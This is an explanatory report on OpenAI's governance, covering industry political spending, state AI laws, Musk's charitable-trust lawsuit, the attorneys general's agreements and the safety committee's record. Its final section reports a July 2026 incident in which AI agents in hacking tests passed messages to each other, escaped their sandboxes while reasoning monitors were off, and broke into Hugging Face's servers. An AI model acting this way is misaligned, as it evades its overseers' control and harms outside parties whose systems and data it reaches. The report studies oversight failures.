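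On the other side, Anthropic (2026) has given $40 million to Public First Action, the nonprofit behind the Public First committees. It wants mandatory testing, independent evaluation and a government power to block dangerous models. Public First Action may not use the $40 million to influence elections, but this restriction is only partly effective, because receiving money for public education lets a group spend more of its other money on campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave $1 million that the Public First super PAC could spend on candidates, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Anthropic itself also gave $900,000 to Democratic committees and turnout efforts in California days before the election, if Attack of the Fanboy's *Anthropic’s $900,000 California Democrats donation explained* (2026)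 is correct. That article relays a New York Post report on a state filing.

### Safety laws and open weights

Opponents of safety laws have often argued that the laws would destroy open models. The argument became prominent in 2024 with SB 1047, a California bill covering models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and it would have allowed the state's attorney general to sue them over catastrophic harm. Meta, a16z and the start-up investor Y Combinator objected that developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers or take responsibility for what those people do to them.

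This was a good objection to the early drafts. Legislators then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, and moved responsibility to anyone who spent more than $10 million modifying a model. The opponents kept campaigning, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He gave a different reason, saying that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them.

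Meta and a16z, which opposed SB 1047, had money at stake. Meta was giving away its Llama models, and a16z had led a large investment in Mistral. OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing mainly that Congress should make such rules. Financial interest does not explain every position. Elon Musk supported the bill even though it would probably have covered xAI, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs.

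In 2025 a federal budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Anthropic lobbied against the moratorium (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*), and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. President Trump responded in December with an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Leading the Future and Build American AI had meanwhile run a $10 million campaign for federal pre-emption of state AI laws.

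xAI went to court itself and sued over Colorado's AI law, as did the Justice Department. Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 before any judge had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The order of events suggests that the suits helped, but Colorado's legislators may have had other reasons.

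Open weights became a central issue again in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model that rivalled the best American ones. The White House accused Moonshot of distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's), and the Treasury secretary raised the possibility of sanctions. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and about two dozen other organisations published a letter against "premature restrictions on open models". More than 270 companies had signed it within two weeks.

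The signatories argued that outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in open models, while closed models can fail in ways nobody outside detects. They could point to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, which a rogue OpenAI model had just attacked. Hugging Face said it had to defend itself with a Chinese open model because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026) also describes the signatories' irritation at the cost of closed models. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, and Microsoft and the software company Palantir would like their customers to have cheaper models.

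OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, was among those who accused Anthropic of trying to hobble Chinese competitors. Amodei replied that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*). He asked for tighter chip controls, action against distillation, and safety tests for both open and closed models. *Cui Bono*, a commentary on the dispute, observes that these proposals match Anthropic's commercial position. The first two would hurt its cheapest rivals. Testing is harder to dismiss as self-interest, since Anthropic's own models would also have to pass. Developers that cannot monitor their users may find the tests harder to pass, but that is a reason to require testing if the danger is real.

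The industry's political spending has not yet secured federal pre-emption of state AI laws. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from adding certain duties on developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic sponsor is now rewriting it to preserve stricter state laws, and that Democrats will control both chambers from January.

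### Access to governments, and governments as investors

Musk had the most direct access of any backer. He spent more than $250 million helping to elect Trump in 2024, then led the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office, from January to May 2025 while he owned xAI. In May 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that he had warned Emirati officials that Trump would not approve a planned OpenAI data centre in Abu Dhabi unless xAI was included. If the report is right, he tried to use his position against a competitor, but the project went ahead without xAI. According to The Straits Times' *US midterms*, he was also the largest donor of the 2026 elections, at more than $445 million. But nearly half of that went on a losing Senate race in Texas, and AI policy may have had little to do with the spending.

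Nvidia, an investor in OpenAI, had more success. After months of lobbying by its chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed in December 2025 to let the company sell a powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Google, Amazon, Meta and Nvidia had each given $1 million to Trump's inauguration, according to the Brennan Center for Justice. Huang's lobbying and the decision that followed are documented, but it is only a suspicion that the inauguration gifts bought any particular policy.

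Gulf states have become shareholders in several developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in OpenAI and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic had been wary of Gulf investment. One of its advisers opposed the administration's AI deal with Gulf states in May 2025, but in September the Qatari fund joined Anthropic's $13 billion funding round. Euro2day's *Anthropic* quotes a memo in which Amodei told staff it is hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever benefit from its success.

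No public evidence shows that a Gulf fund has changed a developer's decision on safety or release. At Anthropic, such a fund could not elect a director against the founders' wishes. Its leverage would come from the next funding round, as Musk's did at OpenAI in 2017. A developer that expects to need more money may avoid offending a government even if no one asks it to.

The Chinese government has more formal power over its country's developers. Companies offering chatbots to the public must register them with the regulator and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". State funds own part of Zhipu, which releases open weights. The Pentagon lists Alibaba, another open-weight developer, as a Chinese military company. When the US government considered penalties over distillation in July 2026, the Chinese government threatened to retaliate. This shows that the state regulates developers,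 invests in them and gives them diplomatic protection, but not that it orders them to publish weights. A company trying to win foreign users from better-known American rivals has good reasons to publish them anyway.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit to demand documents from several nonprofits that had criticised its restructuring, including Encode and The Midas Project. In October, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had served him a subpoena at home. In it, OpenAI asked for his private messages about SB 53, a California AI transparency law that Encode had supported.

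Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief on Musk's side, and that OpenAI was entitled to ask who was funding it and whether Musk was involved. Both nonprofits denied that he was. Kwon's question was fair in a lawsuit against a very rich competitor, but it does not explain the request about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Calvin called the subpoena intimidation. The subpoena's breadth supports that view, though OpenAI's motive can only be inferred. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

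### The gap in OpenAI's conditions

Federal tax law forbids charities to take part in election campaigns and limits how much they may lobby. These restrictions bind the OpenAI Foundation but not OpenAI Group, Brockman or a16z. OpenAI Group abstains from super PACs under a policy it can change. In its Charter, OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and "stakeholders" that could compromise broad benefit. A president who funds a campaign against safety laws arguably creates such a conflict, but the Charter provides no procedure for deciding whether one exists.

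The 2025 conditions require directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, but Not For Private Gain points out that this rule does not explicitly cover lobbying. A director could argue that opposing a safety law is a safety decision, but the company could as easily call it a business decision and weigh the cost of compliance to shareholders. The attorneys general could still act if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, but they would have to prove this from lobbying that happens largely in private.

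In early 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability. It dropped the bill after employees objected and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. A commitment that covered lobbying would have required the directors to justify the first position by the mission alone, before the company took it. To do that, it would need to contain:

- a definition of political activity that includes trade associations, advocacy nonprofits, lawsuits against regulation and legal demands on critics, as well as direct lobbying;
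- approval by Foundation directors who do not sit on OpenAI Group's board, since the others would be reviewing themselves;
- prompt publication of each position, the amendments the company asked for, the money it spent and its reasons;
- disclosure of large political gifts by directors and executives, who would then take no part in decisions on the same laws;
- a place in OpenAI Group's certificate or the California memorandum, so that the company could not quietly drop it.

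The requirement to publish reasons matters most. The mission is so broad that others need a public explanation to judge whether the directors believe what they argue in its name. A ban on personal donations would probably fail, because California law stops employers from controlling their employees' politics. The attorneys general should enforce only the procedure, not the content of the company's political positions. Officials who could punish a company for opposing a bill would have power over its political speech, including its speech about their own powers. None of these terms would bind a16z, which made no promise to OpenAI and can keep funding whichever candidates it likes.

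## Who can enforce a founding promise

A charity that abandons its purpose breaks the law, but a judge can act only when someone with the right to sue brings a case. OpenAI's purpose is to benefit all of humanity, but very few people have the right to sue if it abandons that purpose.

### Who may sue a charity

Most enforcement falls to state attorneys general, the chief legal officers of the American states. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". This is a very broad duty for an office in a state of about a million people. California's attorney general also supervises OpenAI, because the nonprofit operates and holds charitable assets there.

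Members of the public generally cannot sue a charity over its decisions. If they could, the charity would spend its donors' money on lawyers. California once let only the attorney general enforce a charitable trust. In 1964 the state's Supreme Court extended the right to people with a "special interest" in the trust, such as trustees, partly because relying on one official was impractical. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers recounts this history in a January 2026 ruling on Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, reproduced in FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

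A nonprofit's directors can go to court much as trustees can. Musk had left the board in 2018, so the judge held that he needed some other interest in OpenAI's assets to sue. All but two of the OpenAI Foundation's directors would be suing over decisions they helped make on OpenAI Group's board. The two exceptions, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, are better placed to sue, but a worried director would probably call the attorney general first.

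The law on whether donors can sue has changed. An influential summary of American trust law, the *Restatement of Trusts*, said in 1959 that a donor could not sue merely because he had created the trust. The 2012 edition says he can. A California court had already allowed such a suit in 2005, when a donor who had paid for a professorship in heart and chest surgery complained that the University of California, Los Angeles, had not appointed anyone qualified. Gonzalez Rogers relied on the 2012 edition and the California case to let Musk sue.

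OpenAI objected that most of Musk's money had come through donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gets his tax deduction immediately, but the fund then owns the money and may ignore his advice about where to send it. The judge saw no reason why this should take away Musk's right to sue, since the funds had followed his advice. The opposite ruling would have left many charitable gifts without a donor who could enforce their terms.

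The donor must still prove that his gift created a charitable trust. A gift does so if it is for a specific purpose, even one the charity already pursues, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. A gift to a hospital "to support medical research" is enough. The difference can be small, and a donor who has put his conditions in writing will find it much easier to prove that his gift had a specific purpose.

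A private person can also ask the attorney general for permission to sue in the state's name, as a relator. Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director who works for him, applied in California. The attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's court filing, *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Musk then had to rely on his own rights as a donor.

### How the attorneys general negotiated

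Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to become a for-profit company. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. In December 2024, OpenAI published its plan to end the nonprofit's control of the business. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation for about 18 months.

Two coalitions wrote to the attorneys general in April 2025. Neither could sue, so they tried to persuade the officials who could. Part of Not for Private Gain (2025) argues that both officials could enforce the directors' duty to the public as long as the nonprofit ran the business. Under the December plan, only shareholders could sue over decisions about AGI, and they would usually want more profit.

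The letter also quoted Sam Altman's 2023 testimony to Congress, in which he described nonprofit control, the profit cap and a majority of independent directors as safeguards for the mission. The signatories asked the attorneys general to find out why these safeguards had become obstacles a year later, and to stop the restructuring if it removed the nonprofit's control.

The other coalition, organised by the San Francisco Foundation, went further and asked California to have OpenAI's charitable assets properly valued and handed to charities independent of OpenAI.

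OpenAI replied to the San Francisco coalition on 15 May, ten days after announcing that the nonprofit would stay in control. Its lawyers wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to eliminate that control. Their statement was correct by then, but the coalition had described the plan accurately when it wrote on 9 April.

OpenAI's reply is stronger on the charge that it failed to protect the nonprofit's property. OpenAI told the coalition that the nonprofit had transferred assets to the capped-profit company in 2019 at fair market value, based on an independent valuation, and had received a stake in the company in return. It compared itself to the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit that owns the company behind the Firefox browser. A fair price answers the coalition's charge that OpenAI gave charitable property away, but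 it does not show that the company used the technology as the nonprofit's purpose required.

OpenAI also rejected a comparison with California's actions in the 1990s over nonprofit health providers that became for-profit companies. It said those cases relied on a statute about nonprofits that run health facilities. If so, the attorneys general had to rely on general charity law, which makes it less certain how much they could have won in court.

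They did not have to test this in court. Investors had made billions of dollars in funding conditional on a restructuring, some of it on completion by the end of 2025, so a lawsuit could have hurt OpenAI badly even if the states eventually lost. Jennings's office says that OpenAI changed its plan after "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta, and OpenAI also credits talks with both offices. The letters probably mattered less, because Delaware had already been reviewing the plan for six months when they arrived, but they gave the officials legal arguments and public support.

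In October 2025 both attorneys general agreed not to object to the recapitalization, on conditions that preserved the Foundation's control. Neither ruled that OpenAI had kept its founding promises. Bonta's agreement also depended on OpenAI having disclosed all material facts, and he accepted its assurance that the deal was financially fair to the nonprofit. If OpenAI misled him, he could reopen the matter.

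### What California can do with its agreement

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires senior managers of OpenAI Group to be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of the Foundation's mission and strategy committee to be available twice a year. OpenAI must help set the agenda and give the office timely information about its operations and progress towards its mission. It must also publish a report on that progress at least once a year.

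OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before a change of control or mission, or before either headquarters leaves California, so that the state has time to go to court. The notice does not count as filed, and the 21 days do not begin, until it contains every material fact. Three weeks is a short time to review a merger or a new share structure, and the memorandum does not let the attorney general extend the period once a complete notice has arrived.

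Either side can take a dispute about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, so the state doesn't have to argue over where to sue. The state could prove that OpenAI failed to give notice using only the memorandum and the relevant dates, while a claim that the directors betrayed the mission could take years to prove. The agreement has no end date, and neither side can terminate it alone.

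But the memorandum does not set any fines, so a judge would have to decide the penalty for a breach. Only the state and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation are parties to it, so if OpenAI Group broke a condition, the state would probably have to argue that the Foundation had failed to make its subsidiary comply. The person who signed for the Foundation was a lawyer at one of the operating companies it is supposed to control.

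The state also has a financial interest in OpenAI. According to the memorandum, the company provides thousands of jobs, adds more than a billion dollars a year to California's economy, and plans to hire more people there. This doesn't prove that Bonta went easy on OpenAI, and he helped preserve the nonprofit's control. Still, a later attorney general who threatened to sue would be threatening a large employer that could move. LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* reported critics' view that the agreement had many gaps.

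### Musk's claims against OpenAI

Musk first sued in February 2024, and in August of that year he filed the federal case that later went to trial. He had given OpenAI about $38 million, including $12.7 million for its offices. Not for Private Gain puts total donations to OpenAI at $130.5 million, so he supplied about 29% of them. He kept paying the rent after he left the board, and made his last payment in September 2020.

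Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 to block the restructuring while the case went on. She wrote that it was "a toss-up" whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. She offered an early trial on that question because of the public interest and because the whole case might not be ready until 2027 or 2028. The trial still began six months after the recapitalization, so Musk had to ask her to undo a completed deal.

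By then his case against OpenAI, Altman and Greg Brockman had narrowed to two claims, as Fortune (2026) reported. The first was breach of charitable trust. Musk said he had donated on the terms that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and would open-source its technology, and that the defendants had broken both terms. The second was unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He also accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach.

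Musk asked for as much as $134 billion for the nonprofit rather than himself, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). He also wanted the judge to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and unwind the recapitalization.

Musk's most damaging evidence came from Brockman's private notes of 2017, which Musk called a diary. When Musk threatened that September to stop funding OpenAI, Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman sent a similar assurance through Zilis. In November Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie" (a b-corp here is a for-profit company with a social purpose). He also wrote that it would be wrong "to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without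 him, and elsewhere asked himself what would take him to $1 billion.

The notes are strong evidence that Brockman was less committed to the nonprofit than he had led Musk to believe. They are weaker evidence of a charitable trust, because they record his intentions in late 2017, after Musk had given most of the money. OpenAI also did not convert three months later, and its nonprofit controlled the capped-profit company it created in 2019.

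The events of 2019 help Musk more. OpenAI moved all its employees and "substantially all" of the intellectual property it had developed into the new company. The total cap on profits was above $250 billion. The judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the size of the cap.

Microsoft's records suggest that some of its executives saw a problem. In early 2018, when Altman described a planned commercial venture, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about it. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

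### The defence that the gifts had no strings

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy told the jury that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's gifts, or any commitment to keep the business a nonprofit. She ridiculed the idea that conditions on old donations could "last forever". Musk had taken part in the talks about a for-profit company, and had proposed in early 2018 that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, his car company, "as its cash cow". On open source, he had agreed in 2016 that OpenAI did not have to keep sharing its science indefinitely.

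OpenAI also argued that the charity was better off. John Coates, a Harvard law professor testifying for the defence, said the for-profit company had generated around $200 billion in value for the nonprofit, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, replied that a bank robber who takes a million dollars cannot defend himself by saying he left $100 million behind. He also compared the for-profit company to a museum gift shop that takes over the museum and sells the Picassos, the Daily Journal reported.

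Both of Molo's comparisons apply only if somebody took something that belonged to the charity. The nonprofit had received a stake in return for its assets and, as OpenAI's lawyers stressed, still controlled the business. But if the purpose of Musk's gift was open research that nobody owned for profit, a very large shareholding is a poor substitute. The dispute therefore depended heavily on what he and the other founders had agreed, much of it in conversations and friendly emails. OpenAI probably had the better case on the terms of the gifts, even though Brockman's notes made the company look dishonest.

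### What the jury and the judge decided

On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for less than two hours, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, an account of the case by Chinese lawyers, reports that the first question on the verdict form was whether the legal time limit barred the charitable trust claim. The jurors answered yes, and gave the same answer on unjust enrichment. Under the form's instructions they then had to stop, so they never considered the terms of the gifts.

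The jury was advisory, so its answers did not bind the judge, Gonzalez Rogers. She adopted them that day and confirmed this in an order two days later. Gold and Delouya report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust, whether OpenAI had breached one, or whether Microsoft had helped. The jury also didn't decide either of the claims that the two sides made after the verdict. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said the verdict confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor, and Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves "by stealing a charity".

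The time limit was three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the resulting cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022, with November 2021 for the remaining claim, the one against Microsoft. The clock starts when a person discovers the wrong or should have discovered it. Musk said that he had not understood what OpenAI was doing until 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion. The court record contained several earlier warnings:

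- In August 2018 Altman sent him draft terms for the for-profit company, and Musk did not reply.
- In March 2019, after reading press reports about the company, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in it.
- In July 2019 Microsoft publicly announced its first $1 billion investment.
- In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that Microsoft's exclusive licence to GPT-3 seemed "like the opposite of open" and that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

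The last of these is very hard to reconcile with a discovery in 2023. Musk complained after the verdict that the judge had given people a licence to loot charities if they could keep it quiet for a few years. But the time limit for suing does not run while a wrong is hidden from someone who could not reasonably have found it. In this case, both OpenAI's changes and Musk's objections were public.

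Musk's better argument was that OpenAI had changed gradually. In 2019, Altman told him that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit". If Musk had sued in 2020, OpenAI could have answered that the nonprofit was still in charge and that profits were capped. OpenAI did not publish its plan to give up that control until four months after he filed the federal suit. A donor to a charity that changes gradually may therefore be unable to prove a breach for several years, and by then be too late to sue.

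### The appeal and the remaining claims

Musk said he would appeal. He would normally have to wait until the rest of the lawsuit ends, so on 19 May he asked the judge for a separate final judgment that would let him appeal at once. By mid-August, according to Mondaq, she had not granted it and he had not filed an appeal. In late November, Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that he had said he would appeal. Musk's company xAI has taken a different case, about trade secrets, to the appeals court.

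If Musk appeals, he will probably have to challenge a finding about what he knew and when, and appeals judges rarely overturn findings of fact. Fortune (2026) noted that Gonzalez Rogers herself suggested he would struggle. The jury's verdict technically has no standing on appeal, because only the judge's findings count, but the law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that a jury can make the outcome look more legitimate. A successful appeal would most likely send the unanswered questions back for another trial rather than win Musk the case.

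The rest of the lawsuit is mostly about competition. Musk and xAI say that OpenAI and Microsoft shut out rivals by discouraging investors from funding them and by making exclusive deals for technology and computing. In June Gonzalez Rogers doubted these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI, but asked for fuller arguments before ruling. OpenAI also has claims against Musk for unfair competition and interference with its business. In Texas, Musk's companies have a separate competition case against OpenAI over ChatGPT's place on Apple's phones, with a trial due on 15 March 2027.

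NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* reported that on 1 July the judge appointed R. David Proctor, a retired federal judge, to mediate. If the talks fail, he will help her manage the competition claims. The mediation covers every claim that has not reached a final judgment, so Musk could give up his appeal on the charitable trust in exchange for something useful to xAI. The talks are confidential, and no one in them represents the public.

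### Rivals and states as enforcers

Musk owned xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, when he sued, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets. His motives are a good reason to check his evidence and to be careful about the remedies he wanted, since removing OpenAI's leaders just before a stock market listing would have helped xAI. But they don't affect whether his gifts created a trust or whether OpenAI broke a binding promise.

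A rival may also be the only donor willing to pay for such a case, since few people would spend years in court to win money for somebody else's charity. Musk's suit made public Brockman's notes, Microsoft's internal emails, Altman's 2022 message about using an open model to deter competitors, and details of directors' investments. The attorneys general may have seen much of this, but they did not publish it. Anyone judging OpenAI's conduct, including a future attorney general, now has far more evidence because Musk sued.

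But Musk's lawsuit completely failed to enforce the promise itself, while the attorneys general preserved the nonprofit's control without a trial. They could ask for changes to the voting rights, the board and the safety committee, and settle for part of what they wanted. A judge in Musk's case would first have had to find a breach, and then decide whether to undo share sales to investors who had done nothing wrong.

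The attorneys general had the most leverage before October 2025, while OpenAI still needed their agreement to secure its funding. Now that OpenAI has the money and the new structure, California and Delaware have to monitor whether it meets the agreed conditions. Some are easy to check, such as the number of directors who sit only on the Foundation's board. It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI Group's directors ignored profit when they approved a model. OpenAI pays for California's experts only when they review a change that requires 21 days' notice, so the state has to pay for its other monitoring, including its inquiry into the July 2026 incident.

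The verdict does not prevent either attorney general from bringing a charitable trust case, since neither was a party to Musk's lawsuit and Bonta reserved all his rights in the memorandum. But a state that agreed not to object in 2025 would have to explain what it has learned since. If neither state sues and Musk settles, a court may never decide whether OpenAI's founding promises to its donors were binding.

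## Whether nonprofit control has changed safety decisions

Court cases would matter less if nonprofit control already made OpenAI more careful. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release, and the company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety questions. In the year since the recapitalization, OpenAI has had several chances to use these powers.

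### What would count as evidence

The best evidence of the nonprofit's influence would be a decision that lost OpenAI money or time and that its managers would not have made without the nonprofit. For example, the SSC might hold back a model that the company wanted to sell, or insist on a safeguard that managers had rejected as too expensive. Directors might stop a product team from taking computing power promised to safety researchers. A delay alone would be weak evidence, because ordinary companies also postpone products that could harm customers and bring lawsuits.

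Some of these decisions would leave no public trace because the SSC's proceedings are confidential. If managers expect the committee to refuse a model, they may also fix the model before asking, so the committee can influence safety without refusing anything. Public announcements, in contrast, can overstate the role of safety concerns, because a company that announces a delay for safety gains credit with regulators and customers even if the model was late anyway.

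Comparing companies doesn't show whether nonprofit control changes safety decisions. Only a handful train the most capable models, and they differ in leaders, customers, funding and age as well as in legal form. The founders' beliefs also partly determine the legal form. Anthropic's founders set up a trust because they worried about AI, and they would probably have run an ordinary company cautiously too. OpenAI changed its legal form in October 2025, but its models also became much better at hacking over the following year, so either or both could explain a change in its safety decisions.

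### What the committee has done

A few days after the recapitalization, O'Brien asked Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one (*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, 2025). Kolter declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Six months later he testified that the committee had twice formally asked for delays.

His testimony is the best public evidence that a nonprofit body has affected OpenAI's releases. Kolter would not discuss such acts when a journalist asked, which shows how easily they stay hidden. But the two requests do not show whether managers would have delayed the models anyway. Not For Private Gain had asked the attorneys general to require the SSC to keep written records of its decisions on important releases as it made them. Such records could settle the question, at least for the officials who read them.

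Kolter also told O'Brien that the October 2025 agreements largely confirmed powers the SSC already had. If so, the recapitalization changed the committee's legal protection more than the work it does.

At that time, the committee had four members, all part-time directors. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic to expect them to oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff and outside experts. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of OpenAI's sharpest critics, was "cautiously optimistic", provided the committee could hire staff.

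No public evidence shows that nonprofit control has changed safety decisions. In August 2026 the OpenAI Foundation advertised more than 20 jobs, and the ones it described were in medical research, grants, recruitment and administration. In a later notice, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*, it sought someone to give grants to outside researchers and testers. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) may be using OpenAI Group's employees instead, since the California memorandum gives the Foundation access to them. If so, it relies on people whose work it is supposed to check.

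The grants result from OpenAI's structure, because an ordinary company would be less likely to own a charity with billions of dollars to spend on AI safety. The grants could pay for independent tests that OpenAI would not commission, although Not For Private Gain warns that the Foundation may avoid research that finds faults in OpenAI's own models.

### The dissolved safety teams

OpenAI has repeatedly broken up the teams that worked on its most serious risks. In 2024 it dissolved Superalignment, which studied how to control AI more capable than people, and AGI Readiness, which studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for such systems. OpenAI had promised Superalignment 20% of its computing power, but Fortune reported that the team never received it. The nonprofit's board still managed the whole business at the time and did not protect the team's share of computing power.

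Early in 2026 OpenAI disbanded a third team, Mission Alignment, which it had created to promote the company's mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams. Mission Alignment's leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. By mid-August he had left or was leaving OpenAI, along with the heads of safety and ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

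It is harder to tell whether OpenAI disbanded a fourth team, Preparedness, which assessed whether new models could cause catastrophes, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon. In December 2025 OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus shares for someone to lead the work (Fortune, 2025), and it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team at the end of July 2026. OpenAI denied this to TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). It said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain.

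Both accounts describe senior staff dividing the work by subject, so the disagreement is mostly about the word "disbanded". The new arrangement puts risk experts closer to the engineers, which could help them fix problems sooner. But TNW points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. Outsiders also find it harder to tell who should have raised an alarm.

The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign group's assessment from October 2026, counts all four teams as dissolved and dates the end of Preparedness to just before the attack on Hugging Face. The Financial Times dates it after the attack, so the break-up cannot explain that failure. The campaigners are still right about the general pattern. No public record shows the SSC approving or opposing any of these changes.

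### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet, and turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The models worked as agents, choosing and carrying out long series of actions without a person directing each step. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on an internal service, reached the internet, and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to look for the answers.

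OpenAI models gained access to dozens of Hugging Face's servers and copied a limited amount of private data. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, also took part. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) show that staff had several warnings:

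- In late May an internal team saw an agent use the message board and agents reach the internet without permission.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff on call traced it to a hacking test and the message board, and advised that they did not need to stop the test.
- On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken over the internal service, and shut it down. It resumed hacking tests on a rebuilt version two days later.
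- Agents got out again on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July.
- OpenAI's security team noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself. In its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026, it said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible. OpenAI publicly admitted its part five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

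The *OpenAI Report Card* describes the agents as escaping undetected. OpenAI's own account is in some ways worse, because staff had detected part of the activity several weeks earlier and let the tests continue. The managers who handled the 5 July shutdown did not know about the message board or understand what it meant, although colleagues had identified it in June.

During these tests, OpenAI had also left off the monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI estimates that the current version of these programs would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

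The SSC's best-known power, to halt a release, could not have prevented the attack because the main model was not going to be released. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, so it could have asked why the monitors were off. In its August account, OpenAI did not say whether anyone had told the committee about the May and June warnings. If the managers in charge of the response did not understand the warnings, the committee's few part-time directors probably did not either.

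More is known about the weeks after the attack. In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the SSC was overseeing the review and was regularly briefed on new controls that slowed research. This is a plausible case of the structure supporting safety over speed, since directors who are not allowed to consider lost profit were watching how long the controls stayed. But OpenAI did not say that the committee had asked for the controls, or that managers had wanted to lift them earlier. Its blog post of 26 August describes the failures and repairs without mentioning the SSC. OpenAI says at the end of its technical report, published the same day, that the investigation and repairs went through its established safety review and that the SSC provides independent oversight from the board. That passage mentions no decision or request by the committee.

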